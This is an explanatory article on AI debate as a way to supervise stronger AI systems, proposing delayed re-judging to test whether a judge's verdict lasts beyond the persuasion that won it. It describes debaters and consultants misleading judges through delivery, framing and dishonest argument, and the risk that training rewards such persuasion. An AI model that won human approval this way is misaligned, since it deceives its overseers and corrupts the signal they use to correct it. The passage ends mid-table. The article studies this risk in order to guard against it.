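# Delayed re-judging of AI debates: whether a verdict outlasts the persuasion that produced it

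## AI debate and the reason for asking the judge twice

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge chooses between them. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and usually knows less about the question than the debaters do. AI safety researchers study debate as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, because someone who could not have worked out the answer alone may still be able to tell which of two well-informed opponents has the better case. Experimenters normally collect the judge's decision as soon as the arguments end. In delayed re-judging, the same judge answers the question again after a fixed wait, such as a week. If skilful delivery influenced the first decision more than the reasons did, some of that influence may have worn off by then, and the two answers may differ.

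### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game with fixed rules. Two debaters are given a question, such as whether a city should ban private cars from its centre, and each commits to an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a set limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, having been told, for example, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. Because one debater's win is the other's loss, each gains by exposing any flaw in the opponent's last statement.

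Suppose two AI debaters are asked whether a city should ban cars. One answers yes. The other answers no, because a ban would cut disabled residents off from the hospital. The first replies that the city can issue them permits, and the second that the permit office already has a backlog of several months. If the first debater has no reply about the backlog, it loses. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to a point she can assess, without surveying transport policy. Irving and colleagues describe the full case for an answer as a tree of points and counterpoints, far too large for anyone to read. A debate shows a single path through that tree. If both debaters are strong, each has steered towards its best branch, so the path is evidence about the rest of the tree.

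Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on the claim that, in the debate game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. Their theoretical support is an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a quick check H that returns true or false. A single agent that offers a reason x for its answer to a question q can establish anything of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is true". With an opponent who may make any reply y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true", which covers harder problems. If the number of turns may grow as a polynomial in the size of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with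 a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The argument assumes that the judge has limited powers but makes no mistakes, a simplification that Irving and colleagues say a richer theory would have to drop.

The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used no people. A classifier given six random pixels of a handwritten digit named it correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying program took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the games.

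The judge's verdict is also the training signal, so whatever wins the vote becomes more likely in the next debate. Because human judges are slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict their decisions and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer without a debate. Suppose that judges of the car-ban question tend to prefer a vivid story about an ambulance stuck in traffic to a sound estimate of response times. The debaters learn to tell such stories, and the predictor learns to reward them. The user then gets an answer shaped by those stories without having seen the argument.

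### The comparison with a single adviser

Experimenters need a condition without an opponent to find out whether the opponent contributes anything. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used consultancy, in which a judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. They present consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards a model according to human ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from merely plausible ones, the method trains models to sound true.

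Judges answered questions about science fiction stories that they could not read. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, had the full text and could reveal short verified quotations. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), and dishonest human consultants deceived them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage, with judges reaching the right answer in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. This result is weak evidence about stronger persuaders, because GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges were right more often when it was dishonest than when it was honest.

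### Questions without an answer key

Those percentages could be calculated because somebody had marked the right answers beforehand, which nobody can do for the car ban. Part of the dispute is factual, such as the length of the permit backlog, but once the facts are settled, the judge still has to weigh quieter streets against a shopkeeper's trade or a longer journey for someone who walks with difficulty. Questions of strategy are also hard to check afterwards, because a city that bans cars overnight never finds out what a gradual ban would have done. A debater can therefore win the judge's agreement through better reasons or better delivery, and the verdict alone doesn't show which.

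Irving and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a question of preference, where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The decisive arguments are facts about passports, and the reasoning assumes that the judge can already rank any two destinations once she knows the facts. For the car ban, that ranking is itself in doubt. Irving and colleagues concede that a reader might accept that debate works for telling a photograph of a cat from one of a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where it is unclear whether people will let an argument change a mistaken moral sentiment. They also worry about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by its agreement with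 what one already believes.

Michael and colleagues describe a subtler way to mislead a judge. When the right answer depends on the judge's goals and values, a debater might persuade her to frame the question in a way that leads her to an answer against her interests. For example, a judge who has agreed that the car ban is "really" about children's safety has mostly decided her verdict before anyone mentions the permit office.

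In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how presentation affects verdicts on questions with known answers. Changes in how one side presented its case moved the verdicts of 369 human judges 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The judges gave each verdict straight after reading.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) takes human values to be roughly whatever makes people choose as they do, "suitably corrected by reflection". Ideally, the right answer to a question of value is the one a person would give after learning of her own biases, with all the relevant knowledge and as much time to think as she wanted. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell are unsure that it is well defined for real people. They expect debate to amplify whatever tendencies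 the judge brings to it. If she corrects a bias when she sees it, she ends up with better answers than she could have reached alone. If she enjoys hearing her bias confirmed, the debaters learn to confirm it.

Neither a verdict on the car ban a minute after the last statement nor one a week later comes close to that ideal, but after a week the judge has at least slept, walked through the city centre and perhaps thought of an objection that neither debater raised.

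### Judges who already had a view

Michael and colleagues' judges came to each story with no strong opinion, whereas most people already have one about a car ban. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges who already had opinions. From a survey of 650 people in the United States, they selected 68, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed specific claims with a documented answer, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones.

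Each judge first marked the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then read three rounds of argument, either from two copies of GPT-4o debating opposite sides or from a single copy acting as a consultant, and could ask questions in each round. Afterward, the judge marked the claim again, gave a new confidence rating, and wrote a justification. Rahman and colleagues kept 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after the arguments.

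| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

In the headline result, mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The gap for sceptics was 4.7 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Accuracy rose by about seven points in both groups after debate. The gaps differ because, after consultancy, mainstream judges were less accurate than before and sceptics were somewhat more accurate.

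The comparison between procedures is also weaker because Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges at random. They ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the same people for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from using more thoughtful judges who had also had practice. Initial accuracy was similar in the two sets of sessions, but this offers little reassurance, because thoughtful judges might differ from careless ones mainly in how they use the arguments.

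In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge began with the correct answer and met a consultant arguing for the wrong one. The judge gave up the correct answer in about half of these sessions, and in six in ten of those with mainstream judges. We know these judges were misled only because the questions had an answer key. If the claim had been "the city should ban private cars", the same change of mind could have looked like learning.

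Rahman and colleagues tested human judges only on claims about COVID-19, but they also tested AI judges on claims about climate change. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer again cut accuracy sharply, and debate again gave steadier results.

The human judges gave their second judgment directly after the third round, as the last step of a task that took about 11 minutes on average. It shows what they thought while the arguments were still in front of them. It is unknown whether those who had abandoned a correct answer went back to it the next morning.

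### Two ways for a verdict to last

The usual debate experiment measures the immediate verdict, which is the judge's decision right after the debate. A before-and-after design, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), adds a measurement before the debate but none after the immediate verdict. A delayed verdict is the same judge's decision on the same question after a set wait. No published experiment appears to have collected delayed verdicts on AI debates after days or weeks.

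Two proposals resemble delayed re-judging but take place within the debate session. Irving and colleagues propose asking the judge's opinion at several points during a debate, because the debate has not converged if every new statement still sways the judge at the end. Michael and colleagues found that in 8% of the debates their judges got wrong, the judge switched sides and immediately ended the session, so nobody could answer the new reasoning. They suggest requiring at least one more round after a switch. Both checks catch a judge who is still wavering, but they would miss one whom a debater has steadily persuaded and who is, for the moment, quite sure.

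Asking the judge again after a wait might show whether the verdict outlasts the persuasion that produced it. But if the judge of the car-ban debate says yes on the day and again ten days later, there are two quite different possible explanations.

On one account, she has been thinking about the hospital objection. It bothered her, so she went over it and decided that permits would meet it if the city cleared the backlog first. She can say what she gives up by voting for the ban, and she would change her vote if she learned that the backlog couldn't be fixed. Reflection, in this sense, means holding a verdict because one has weighed the reasons, and being ready to change it for better ones.

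On the other account, she told her colleagues that evening that she had decided in favour of the ban. She cycles to work and thinks of herself as someone who supports such things. By the tenth day she can hardly remember what either debater said, and she would see news about the permit office as an excuse. This is entrenchment, which means holding a verdict because one has already given it or because it fits one's identity, regardless of the arguments for it. It can follow a bad argument as easily as a good one, so a verdict won by a trick could last as long as one won honestly.

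Real judges probably hold many of their views for both kinds of reason at once, so the two are harder to separate than the story suggests. The difference still matters to anyone who plans to train an AI system on the answer. Someone who saw only the judge's two verdicts, both yes, couldn't tell which account was true of her. Yet solid evidence about the permit office would change her view only if the first account were true.

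## How a delayed re-judging test is run and read

A delayed re-judging test needs judges who answer twice and a comparison group that never saw the debate. People often change their answers to hard questions for no obvious reason, and without the comparison group it is hard to tell whether judges changed theirs for that reason or because the argument's effect faded.

### The procedure

Suppose a team runs the test on the car ban. Each participant first records a prior view by saying whether the city should ban private cars and rating their confidence from 0 to 100. The rating captures changes that a yes or no would miss, such as when a participant's confidence drops from 90 to 55 but the answer is still yes. Carro et al. and Rahman et al. both opened their sessions in much the same way.

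A computer then assigns participants at random to one of three groups. The first group reads an AI debate about the ban. The second talks to a single AI consultant, which argues for the ban with half of the group and against it with the other half. The third, the control group, spends about as long on an unrelated task. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. Each participant should judge only one debate, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, so that one debate does not influence their judgment of another.

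For the unrelated task, the team could copy the design used in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation, and rated the proposal again. Some talked to a persuader, and the controls talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic. The persuasion effect was the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. Elite competitive debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

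All three groups answer the car-ban question again as soon as they finish. In the debate and consultancy groups, this answer is the immediate verdict. A week later, the team contacts everyone and asks the question again in the same words, which gives the delayed verdict. Some designs add a group that reads the debate without giving an immediate verdict, to test whether stating a verdict makes people more likely to keep it.

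In a debate, unlike a one-sided conversation, two equally good debaters may win over as many judges for the ban as against it. The debate group's average then matches the control group's, even though many of its members have changed their minds, and there is no average effect whose fading can be measured. One solution is to write two versions of the debate with the same facts, one with better delivery on the "yes" side and the other with better delivery on the "no" side, and assign judges to them at random. The difference between the two groups is then the effect of delivery. As a rough idea of its possible size, presentation moved Liu and colleagues' judges by 8.6 points.

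The team also needs several debates on each question. If 200 people all read the same transcript, the result may depend on one lucky remark in it.

### Choosing the wait and the second question

Judges may remember their first verdict and repeat it if the wait is very short. After a very long wait, many will have dropped out, and the remaining effect may be too small to measure. Most studies of repeated moral judgments span a few days to two weeks. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, waited six to eight days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, held ten sessions in two weeks. A team with enough participants can randomly assign them to different waits and plot a decay curve, which shows how fast the effect shrinks.

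The team also has to decide whether judges give their second verdict from memory or after rereading the transcript. A verdict from memory depends on what the judge still remembers of the debate. She may have forgotten the backlog at the permit office and remember only the story of the ambulance stuck in traffic. Rereading reminds her of the reasons, but it also repeats the ambulance story word for word, so a trick that worked the first time could work again. Memory seems the better default for testing whether persuasion lasts. With enough judges, the team could assign half to each version. If the verdicts from memory have changed and the verdicts after rereading have not, forgetting is a likely reason for the change.

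Showing the judge her earlier answer would stop her from misremembering it, but it would also encourage her to repeat it for the sake of consistency. Researchers who study the stability of judgments usually try to hide the repetition. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between sessions, and Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and their features. The team can't disguise a debate about a car ban this way, but it can at least keep the first verdict off the screen until the judge has given her delayed one. It can then show her both answers and ask her to explain any difference.

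Waiting makes little sense with an AI judge. A model normally starts each session with no memory of the last one, so a week changes nothing unless the provider has altered the model. The nearest equivalent is to ask again in different ways. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI judges compared pairs of responses, then judged each pair again under three conditions: an exact repeat of the original prompt, a neutral request to reconsider, and a challenge that expressed doubt, appealed to authority or offered evidence for one response. The exact repeat shows how reproducible the verdict is, and the neutral request shows the effect of merely being asked again. Only changes beyond those can be attributed to persuasion. In a test with people, the control group provides both comparisons at once.

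### Calculating retention

Retention is the delayed persuasion effect divided by the immediate one:

retention = (debate group's delayed share for A − control group's delayed share for A) ÷ (debate group's immediate share for A − control group's immediate share for A)

Let A be the answer "yes, ban cars" and B the answer "no", and suppose the debate and control groups have 200 people each. Straight after the debate, 60% of the debate group choose A, against 45% of the control group. A week later, the figures are 51% and 45%. The persuasion effect has fallen from 15 points to 6, so retention is 6 ÷ 15, or 40%.

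With only 200 people per group, the test can't establish that more than half of the effect disappeared within a week. Chance differences between the groups give the immediate effect a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25 points, and the delayed effect an interval of about −4 to 16. Retention is the delayed effect divided by the immediate effect, so it depends on two uncertain numbers. A delayed effect of 6 points would mean retention of 24% if the true immediate effect were 25 points, but 120% if it were 5. The smaller the immediate effect, the more a small error in it distorts the ratio.

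Because the same people give both verdicts, the errors in the two effects tend to go in the same direction, which makes the estimate of their ratio slightly more precise. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio, takes this into account. In the example, it gives an interval from about −42% to 107%, so the data are consistent with an effect that has reversed, vanished or not faded at all. With 2,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 21% to 58%.

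AI-debate experiments with human judges have been much smaller than that. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five conditions, and their percentages imply about 90 judges in each of the two conditions in which people judged a debate alone. The interval for the difference in final accuracy between those two conditions ran from −15.0 to +13.3 points. A persuasion effect that has faded for a week would be even harder to measure with groups that size.

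A team can narrow the intervals without recruiting more judges by adjusting for the judges' prior views. Much of the variation among judges existed before the debate, and a statistical model can remove part of it. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted their estimates this way. If the immediate effect is still hard to tell from zero, the ratio means very little, and reporting the two effects and their difference is better. In the example, the difference is 9 points, with an interval from about −1 to 19.

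### Why counting changed answers misleads

The test needs a control group because some judges change their answer during the week even if they haven't seen a debate. In the example, 60 of the 200 debate judges switched sides, but so did 40 of the 200 controls. Without the controls, all 60 switches could be mistaken for the debate's influence wearing off.

| Group | A both times | A, then B | B, then A | B both times |
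|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 81 | 39 | 21 | 59 |
| Control | 70 | 20 | 20 | 90 |

In the control group, the switches in the two directions cancel out, so the share choosing A stays at 45%. In the debate group, 39 people left A and 21 joined it, a net loss of 18 people, which is the 9-point fall. The total number of switches mostly measures noise because, judging by the control group, about 40 of the 60 would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which 40.

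A control group in which one person in five changes sides is in line with what happens when researchers ask people the same moral question twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice a few people to save others. The participants rated the act on a seven-point scale, then rated it again about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% of them moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, with an average of 14%. The people who crossed it made large shifts, averaging 3.6 points.

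Some of them may have thought about the dilemma during the week and found a better answer. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third session and analysed the answers of 241 people. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, although 54% of the original 288 had crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma between the first two sessions. Those who had changed sides once were also much more likely to do so again, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong expected a change made for good reasons to last. This isn't conclusive, because someone can think carefully about a close question and change her mind twice, but most of the changes do not look like the result of a week's reflection.

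Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in every session. In the larger of their two studies, the 52 participants almost never departed from their usual choice when one patient had an obviously stronger claim, but did so 12% to 14% of the time when the choice was controversial. The rate of switching between two sessions is higher, because the less usual answer can come in either session. Someone who gives that answer 14% of the time, independently on each occasion, will switch about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Because some people are much steadier than others, the average is roughly 20%, the rate in the example's control group.

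Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these changes. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice, and participants went back to correct a choice less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 seconds for one pair of patients. Most of the unstable choices were ones where the participant seemed to give the two patients nearly equal priority.

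In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger study of the same kind with 404 people. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. A car ban involves many trade-offs, so a team should expect a lot of switching. It can't use the rate from a study of kidneys, though, and has to measure the rate for its own question with its own controls.

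Rahman and colleagues' data hint that noise appears within minutes. In 225 of their consultancy sessions, the consultant argued for the answer the judge had already given, yet the judge switched to the opposite answer in 31 of them (14%). Some of these judges may have reacted against a weak case, but others had probably been nearly undecided from the start. Across the whole study, judges changed their answer in 24% to 38% of sessions, depending on the procedure and their prior beliefs. Overall accuracy changed far less because many of the changes cancelled out.

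### Noise in AI judges

AI judges also change their verdicts without a delay. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the same comparison that day. She used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 and set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, but the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts.

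As in the control group, most of the changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. Close calls changed more often. Outcomes that had been exact ties in a separate run changed 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with the two largest margins. An AI judge of the car-ban debate might therefore reverse its verdict on a rerun even though nothing had persuaded it, so a team should run the same judge many times before drawing conclusions from a single reversal.

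Researchers can subtract this noise from the changes they see after a treatment, but only if the judge is fairly consistent. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested in *JudgeSense* whether an AI judge gives the same verdict when someone rewords its instructions. They ran each prompt twice without changing it and subtracted the judge's disagreement with itself from its disagreement across wordings. They found that this method fails when a judge is very inconsistent, because it already disagrees with itself so often that rewording can add little disagreement, which makes it look insensitive to wording. They therefore do not interpret the result for any judge that agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

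The human controls in the example agreed with themselves only 80% of the time. Retention can still be worth calculating because it depends on group averages, where random switches largely cancel out. But with that much noise, a claim that a particular judge was swayed by the debate and later recovered would be little more than a guess.

### Judges who do not come back

Some participants will ignore the second invitation, and they may differ from those who accept it. Return rates vary widely. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 394 people passed the attention check in the first session, and 356 of them returned a week later. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to complete five sessions. Of the 1,227 people who passed all their attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five.

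Even a little dropout can badly distort the estimate if it depends on the verdict. For example, 20 of the 39 debate judges who moved from A to B might ignore the second invitation, perhaps because they feel foolish about having changed their minds, while all the controls reply. Of the 180 debate judges who reply, 102 (57%) choose A. The delayed effect then appears to be almost 12 points, and apparent retention rises from 40% to 78%. Excluding the 20 from the immediate verdict as well increases the error, raising apparent retention to 110%.

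A common correction gives more weight to returning judges who resemble the missing ones. Here, 100 of the 120 debate judges who first chose A returned, so each would count as 1.2 people. This works if the missing judges would have answered like the returning judges with the same recorded characteristics. But in this example, the missing judges stayed away because they had changed their minds. Weighting therefore gives extra influence to people who mostly stuck with A, and retention comes out at 94%.

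A more cautious method is to calculate the result twice, first as if all the missing judges had chosen B and then as if they had all chosen A. This gives a range for retention of 40% to 107%, before allowing for sampling error. The range is wide, but it contains the true figure. With many more missing judges it would be too wide to be useful, so the best remedy is to keep people in the study. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong paid one dollar per session and a bonus of $1.25 for completing all three. The team should also report dropout separately for each group. If many more people drop out of the debate group than the control group, the two are no longer comparable, even if the computer assigned people to them carefully.

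### Unusual first answers

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one, because the luck that helped produce the first does not repeat. In a delayed re-judging test, it can look the same as fading persuasion.

The team should compare the whole debate group with the whole control group, not just follow the judges who chose A straight after the debate. People selected for choosing A can only stay with it or leave it, so random switching will always seem to weaken the verdict. A week later, 39 of the 120 judges who chose A after the debate have left it, or about a third. But so have 20 of the 90 controls who chose A at the same point, and no debater had persuaded them. If the team wants to look at a subgroup, it should define it by the prior view, which everyone gave before the computer assigned them to a group.

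The same thing can happen to whole experiments. A team that tries 20 debates and follows up only the one with the largest immediate effect has probably chosen a debate that was persuasive but whose measured effect was also inflated by chance. That inflation will be gone a week later, so retention will look too low. To avoid this, the team can choose its questions in advance, or select debates with one set of judges and measure the immediate and delayed effects with another.

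Carro and colleagues' main result may be partly due to an unusually low starting point. Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges in the debate group chose the correct answer, compared with 50% to 52% in the other conditions with human judges. After the debate, 57.6% did. If the debate group started low partly by chance, some of its judges would have switched to the correct answer when asked again, even without a debate. A control group that answered the same questions twice without a debate would show how many judges switch for this reason.

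### News during the wait

The permit office might clear its backlog on the fourth day of the wait. People in both groups would hear about it, and some would become more supportive of the ban. If the news shifts both groups equally, its effect cancels out when the team subtracts one group's result from the other's, which is a good reason to question both groups at the same time.

However, the news may not move both groups equally. Someone who read a debate decided by the backlog will probably care more about the backlog ending than someone who chatted about a neutral topic. The delayed effect then combines what remains of the debate's effect with the debate judges' stronger reaction to the news, and subtraction cannot separate the two. To limit this problem, the team can avoid questions on which a decision is due during the wait. It can also start judges on different dates, so that no single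 event reaches everyone at the same stage.

After the last verdict, it makes sense to ask the judges what they have read about the question and whether they have discussed it, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did at the end of their third session. Asking before the verdict would remind judges of arguments they might otherwise have forgotten. The answers can help explain an odd result, but the team shouldn't use them to exclude judges who came across the news. A judge may have looked up the permit office only because a debater mentioned it, and excluding her would remove part of the debate's effect.

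## How the effect of a persuasive message fades

The 40% retention in the worked example was invented. Real figures come mostly from research on political messages, and they range from almost no effect left a week after a run of television advertisements to no clear loss three months after a doorstep conversation. Most of those messages argued for one side, and nobody had to give a verdict on them, so the figures don't transfer directly to a debate about a car ban. But they give a team some idea of how long to wait and what may be happening to its judges in the meantime.

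### Why persuasion wears off

Suppose the story of the ambulance stuck in traffic has won a judge over. A week later she may have forgotten it, or she may remember it well but think first of her usual concerns again, such as how she would get her shopping home. Or a neighbour may have given her a good argument for the other side. Any of these would shrink the persuasion effect, and the retention figure wouldn't show which one did.

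Forgetting an argument changes an opinion only if the opinion still depends on it. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways of forming an opinion. In memory-based evaluation, people answer from what they can recall when asked, so the opinion disappears when they forget the message. In online processing, they adjust a running tally as each message arrives and store only the tally, which can last after they forget the details.

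Both have experimental support. Hill and colleagues describe a study by the political scientist Milton Lodge and others, in which people read the policy positions of invented candidates and rated the candidates after a delay. The ratings reflected all the positions they had read, including those they could no longer recall. But when another researcher gave people one position a week, their ratings mostly followed the latest one. Political messages are usually spread out like this, and Hill and colleagues conclude that most people rely on memory most of the time.

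The return of older considerations is harder to observe. One hint comes from influences that contain no argument. Hill and colleagues cite a finding that a college football team's win on the weekend before an election raised the incumbent's vote by about one percentage point, while earlier wins made no difference. Voters had no reason to forget the earlier wins, so presumably a win put them in a good mood that passed after a few days. Psychologists call this kind of influence priming. Something brings a feeling or consideration to the front of a person's mind and gives it extra weight until other things displace it. Much of the evidence for priming in persuasion is circumstantial, because researchers infer priming from how fast the effect disappears.

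Researchers tested the effect of opposing messages directly in a four-wave panel study that randomly varied the coverage of climate change that people in the United States saw. Science coverage made people's beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action. Sceptical opinion articles weakened those gains, but coverage of the political conflict over climate change did not. Random assignment makes this better evidence than any available for the other two causes of fading. It shows that opposing messages can undo persuasion, but not how much of the fading in ordinary life they cause.

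### Advertisements, articles and conversations

In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment with about $2 million of advertising for the Texas governor's 2006 re-election bid. They randomly assigned the launch date and volume of television advertising in each media market, and a polling team interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. Hill and colleagues put the initial effect at about five percentage points. According to J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, the effect lasted no more than a week after the campaign ended. Gerber and colleagues argue that an effect this brief looks more like priming than online processing.

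Hill and colleagues estimated how fast the effect of campaign advertising fades, using about 12,000 telephone interviews from the last two months of the 2000 presidential campaign. They matched each person's preferred candidate with the advertisements that had run in that person's area over the previous six weeks. The effect shrank by half in about four days, and 5% to 10% of it was left after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, it shrank by half in only one or two days, with no sign of a lasting part. Advertisements were not placed at random in either year, so other campaign activity could have distorted the estimates. This is less of a concern for the 2000 estimates because the presidential advertisements had no measurable effect on people who never watched television news.

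The effects lasted longer in the presidential race than in the smaller races, even though voters in the most contested states heard far more from both sides. In those states, the presidential candidates together bought nearly 40 advertisement viewings per person per day, about five times as many as in the busiest of the smaller races. This is hard to explain if opposing messages are the main cause of decay.

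Short-lived opinions still affected how people voted. In the county results for 2000, an advertisement shown the day before the election had about 28 times the effect, per viewing, of one shown during the preceding six weeks. Similarly, an immediate verdict used to train an AI system could affect that system even if the judge would have changed her mind within days.

Opinion articles had a more lasting effect. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited 3,571 people online and randomly gave each one of five published articles, or none. The articles argued for libertarian policies such as a flat income tax, and took two to four minutes to read. Everyone answered policy questions immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days, without seeing the article again. According to the *Errata* to the paper, the immediate effect averaged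 0.52 standard deviations, which is large for a single article. About half of the effect remained on day 10, and it shrank little more by day 30.

Coppock and colleagues had expected the effect to keep shrinking. They suggest that the immediate effect combined priming, which faded, with new information, which stayed. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the results and did not measure either component. Of the people who began, 84% answered again on day 10 and 69% on day 30. Whether people returned did not detectably depend on which article they had read.

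*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found a less regular pattern with material from the American news channels Fox News and MSNBC. In two experiments, people read articles or watched a clip about breaking up large technology companies, or saw something about food. They then chose which of nine companies the government should break up, and chose again about a week later.

MSNBC's clip raised the average number by 0.49 companies at first and by 0.23 a week later, so 47% of the effect remained. Fox's clip lowered it by 0.31 at first and by 0.11 a week later, so 37% remained, and the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. With articles instead of clips, Fox's effect disappeared almost completely, while MSNBC's grew from 0.17 to 0.24, or about 140% of its original size. This increase is probably due to chance, because the immediate effects were small and only 38%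 of the readers came back.

The most durable effect comes from a field experiment in Miami. After the county passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, canvassers went door to door to talk with voters. Researchers had randomly assigned 1,825 people to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling, and they followed the 501 who answered the door. The conversations about transgender people lasted about ten minutes and raised warmth towards them by about 10 points on a standard survey scale. The two groups still differed clearly after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months.

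Two messages on one issue also faded differently among the same participants. In the six-week survey, everyone watched an advertisement attacking laws of this kind, and support for the law fell in both groups. By the three-month survey, support had returned to its earlier level, but the people who had talked about transgender people were still more supportive than the others.

But the first survey came three days after the conversation, so there was no equivalent of an immediate verdict. The data would look the same if the effect had been twice as large on the doorstep and halved by the third day. They show that the effect remaining on day three lasted, which is impressive, but they don't provide a retention figure comparable with the one for newspaper articles.

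### Two models of decay

The simplest model is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction of what remains each day:

retention after time t = e^(−kt)

The constant k sets how fast the effect fades, and the half-life is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69 / k. If k is 0.1 per day, the half-life is about a week. A 15-point effect would then fall to 7.5 points after one week and 3.75 after two, and would eventually vanish.

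The alternative is a two-part model in which only some of the effect fades:

retention after time t = d + (1 − d)e^(−kt)

Here d is the share of the effect that lasts. If d is 0.3 and k is still 0.1, the 15-point effect falls to about 9.8 points after a week and eventually levels off at 4.5. Setting d to zero gives the exponential model again.

The newspaper articles fit the two-part model much better. An effect that decays exponentially and has halved by day 10 should be down to an eighth by day 30, but about half remained. Even so, the lasting part is only known to have lasted as long as anyone measured it, because an effect with a half-life of a year would look flat over a month.

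In the model, d is an average across readers, so it is not necessarily the share of people who were really convinced. A value of 0.5 could mean that half the readers kept all of their new opinion and the rest lost it, or that every reader kept half. Hill and colleagues lean towards a mixture of people, some of whom store their opinions while most do not, whereas Coppock and colleagues describe a mixture of influences on each reader. The curve is the same in both cases, so a team cannot use it to find out whether a particular judge was swayed.

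### What the models imply for the wait

If persuasion decays exponentially, no part of its effect is permanent, so waiting can't separate a lasting part from a temporary one. The team can only decide how much remaining persuasion it will tolerate, and whether a verdict counts as outlasting the persuasion depends entirely on when the team asks for it again. For example, an eighth of the effect remains after three half-lives, and less than 1% after seven.

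In the two-part model, a natural time to ask again is when the fading part of the effect has mostly gone. After four half-lives, only about 6% of that part remains, so the effect measured then is close to the lasting one. Waiting longer mainly means losing more participants and exposing the rest to more news.

The team cannot tell which model is right from one immediate and one delayed verdict. Retention is 100% at the immediate verdict by definition, so only the delayed verdict provides information about how the effect fades. If retention is r after a wait of t, then for any d from zero up to r, the value k = ln[(1 − d) / (r − d)] / t fits the data perfectly. The table shows three such pairs of d and k for the worked example, in which retention was 40% after a week.

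| Share that lasts (d) | Half-life of the fading part | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3 days | 68% | 40% | 16% | 2% |
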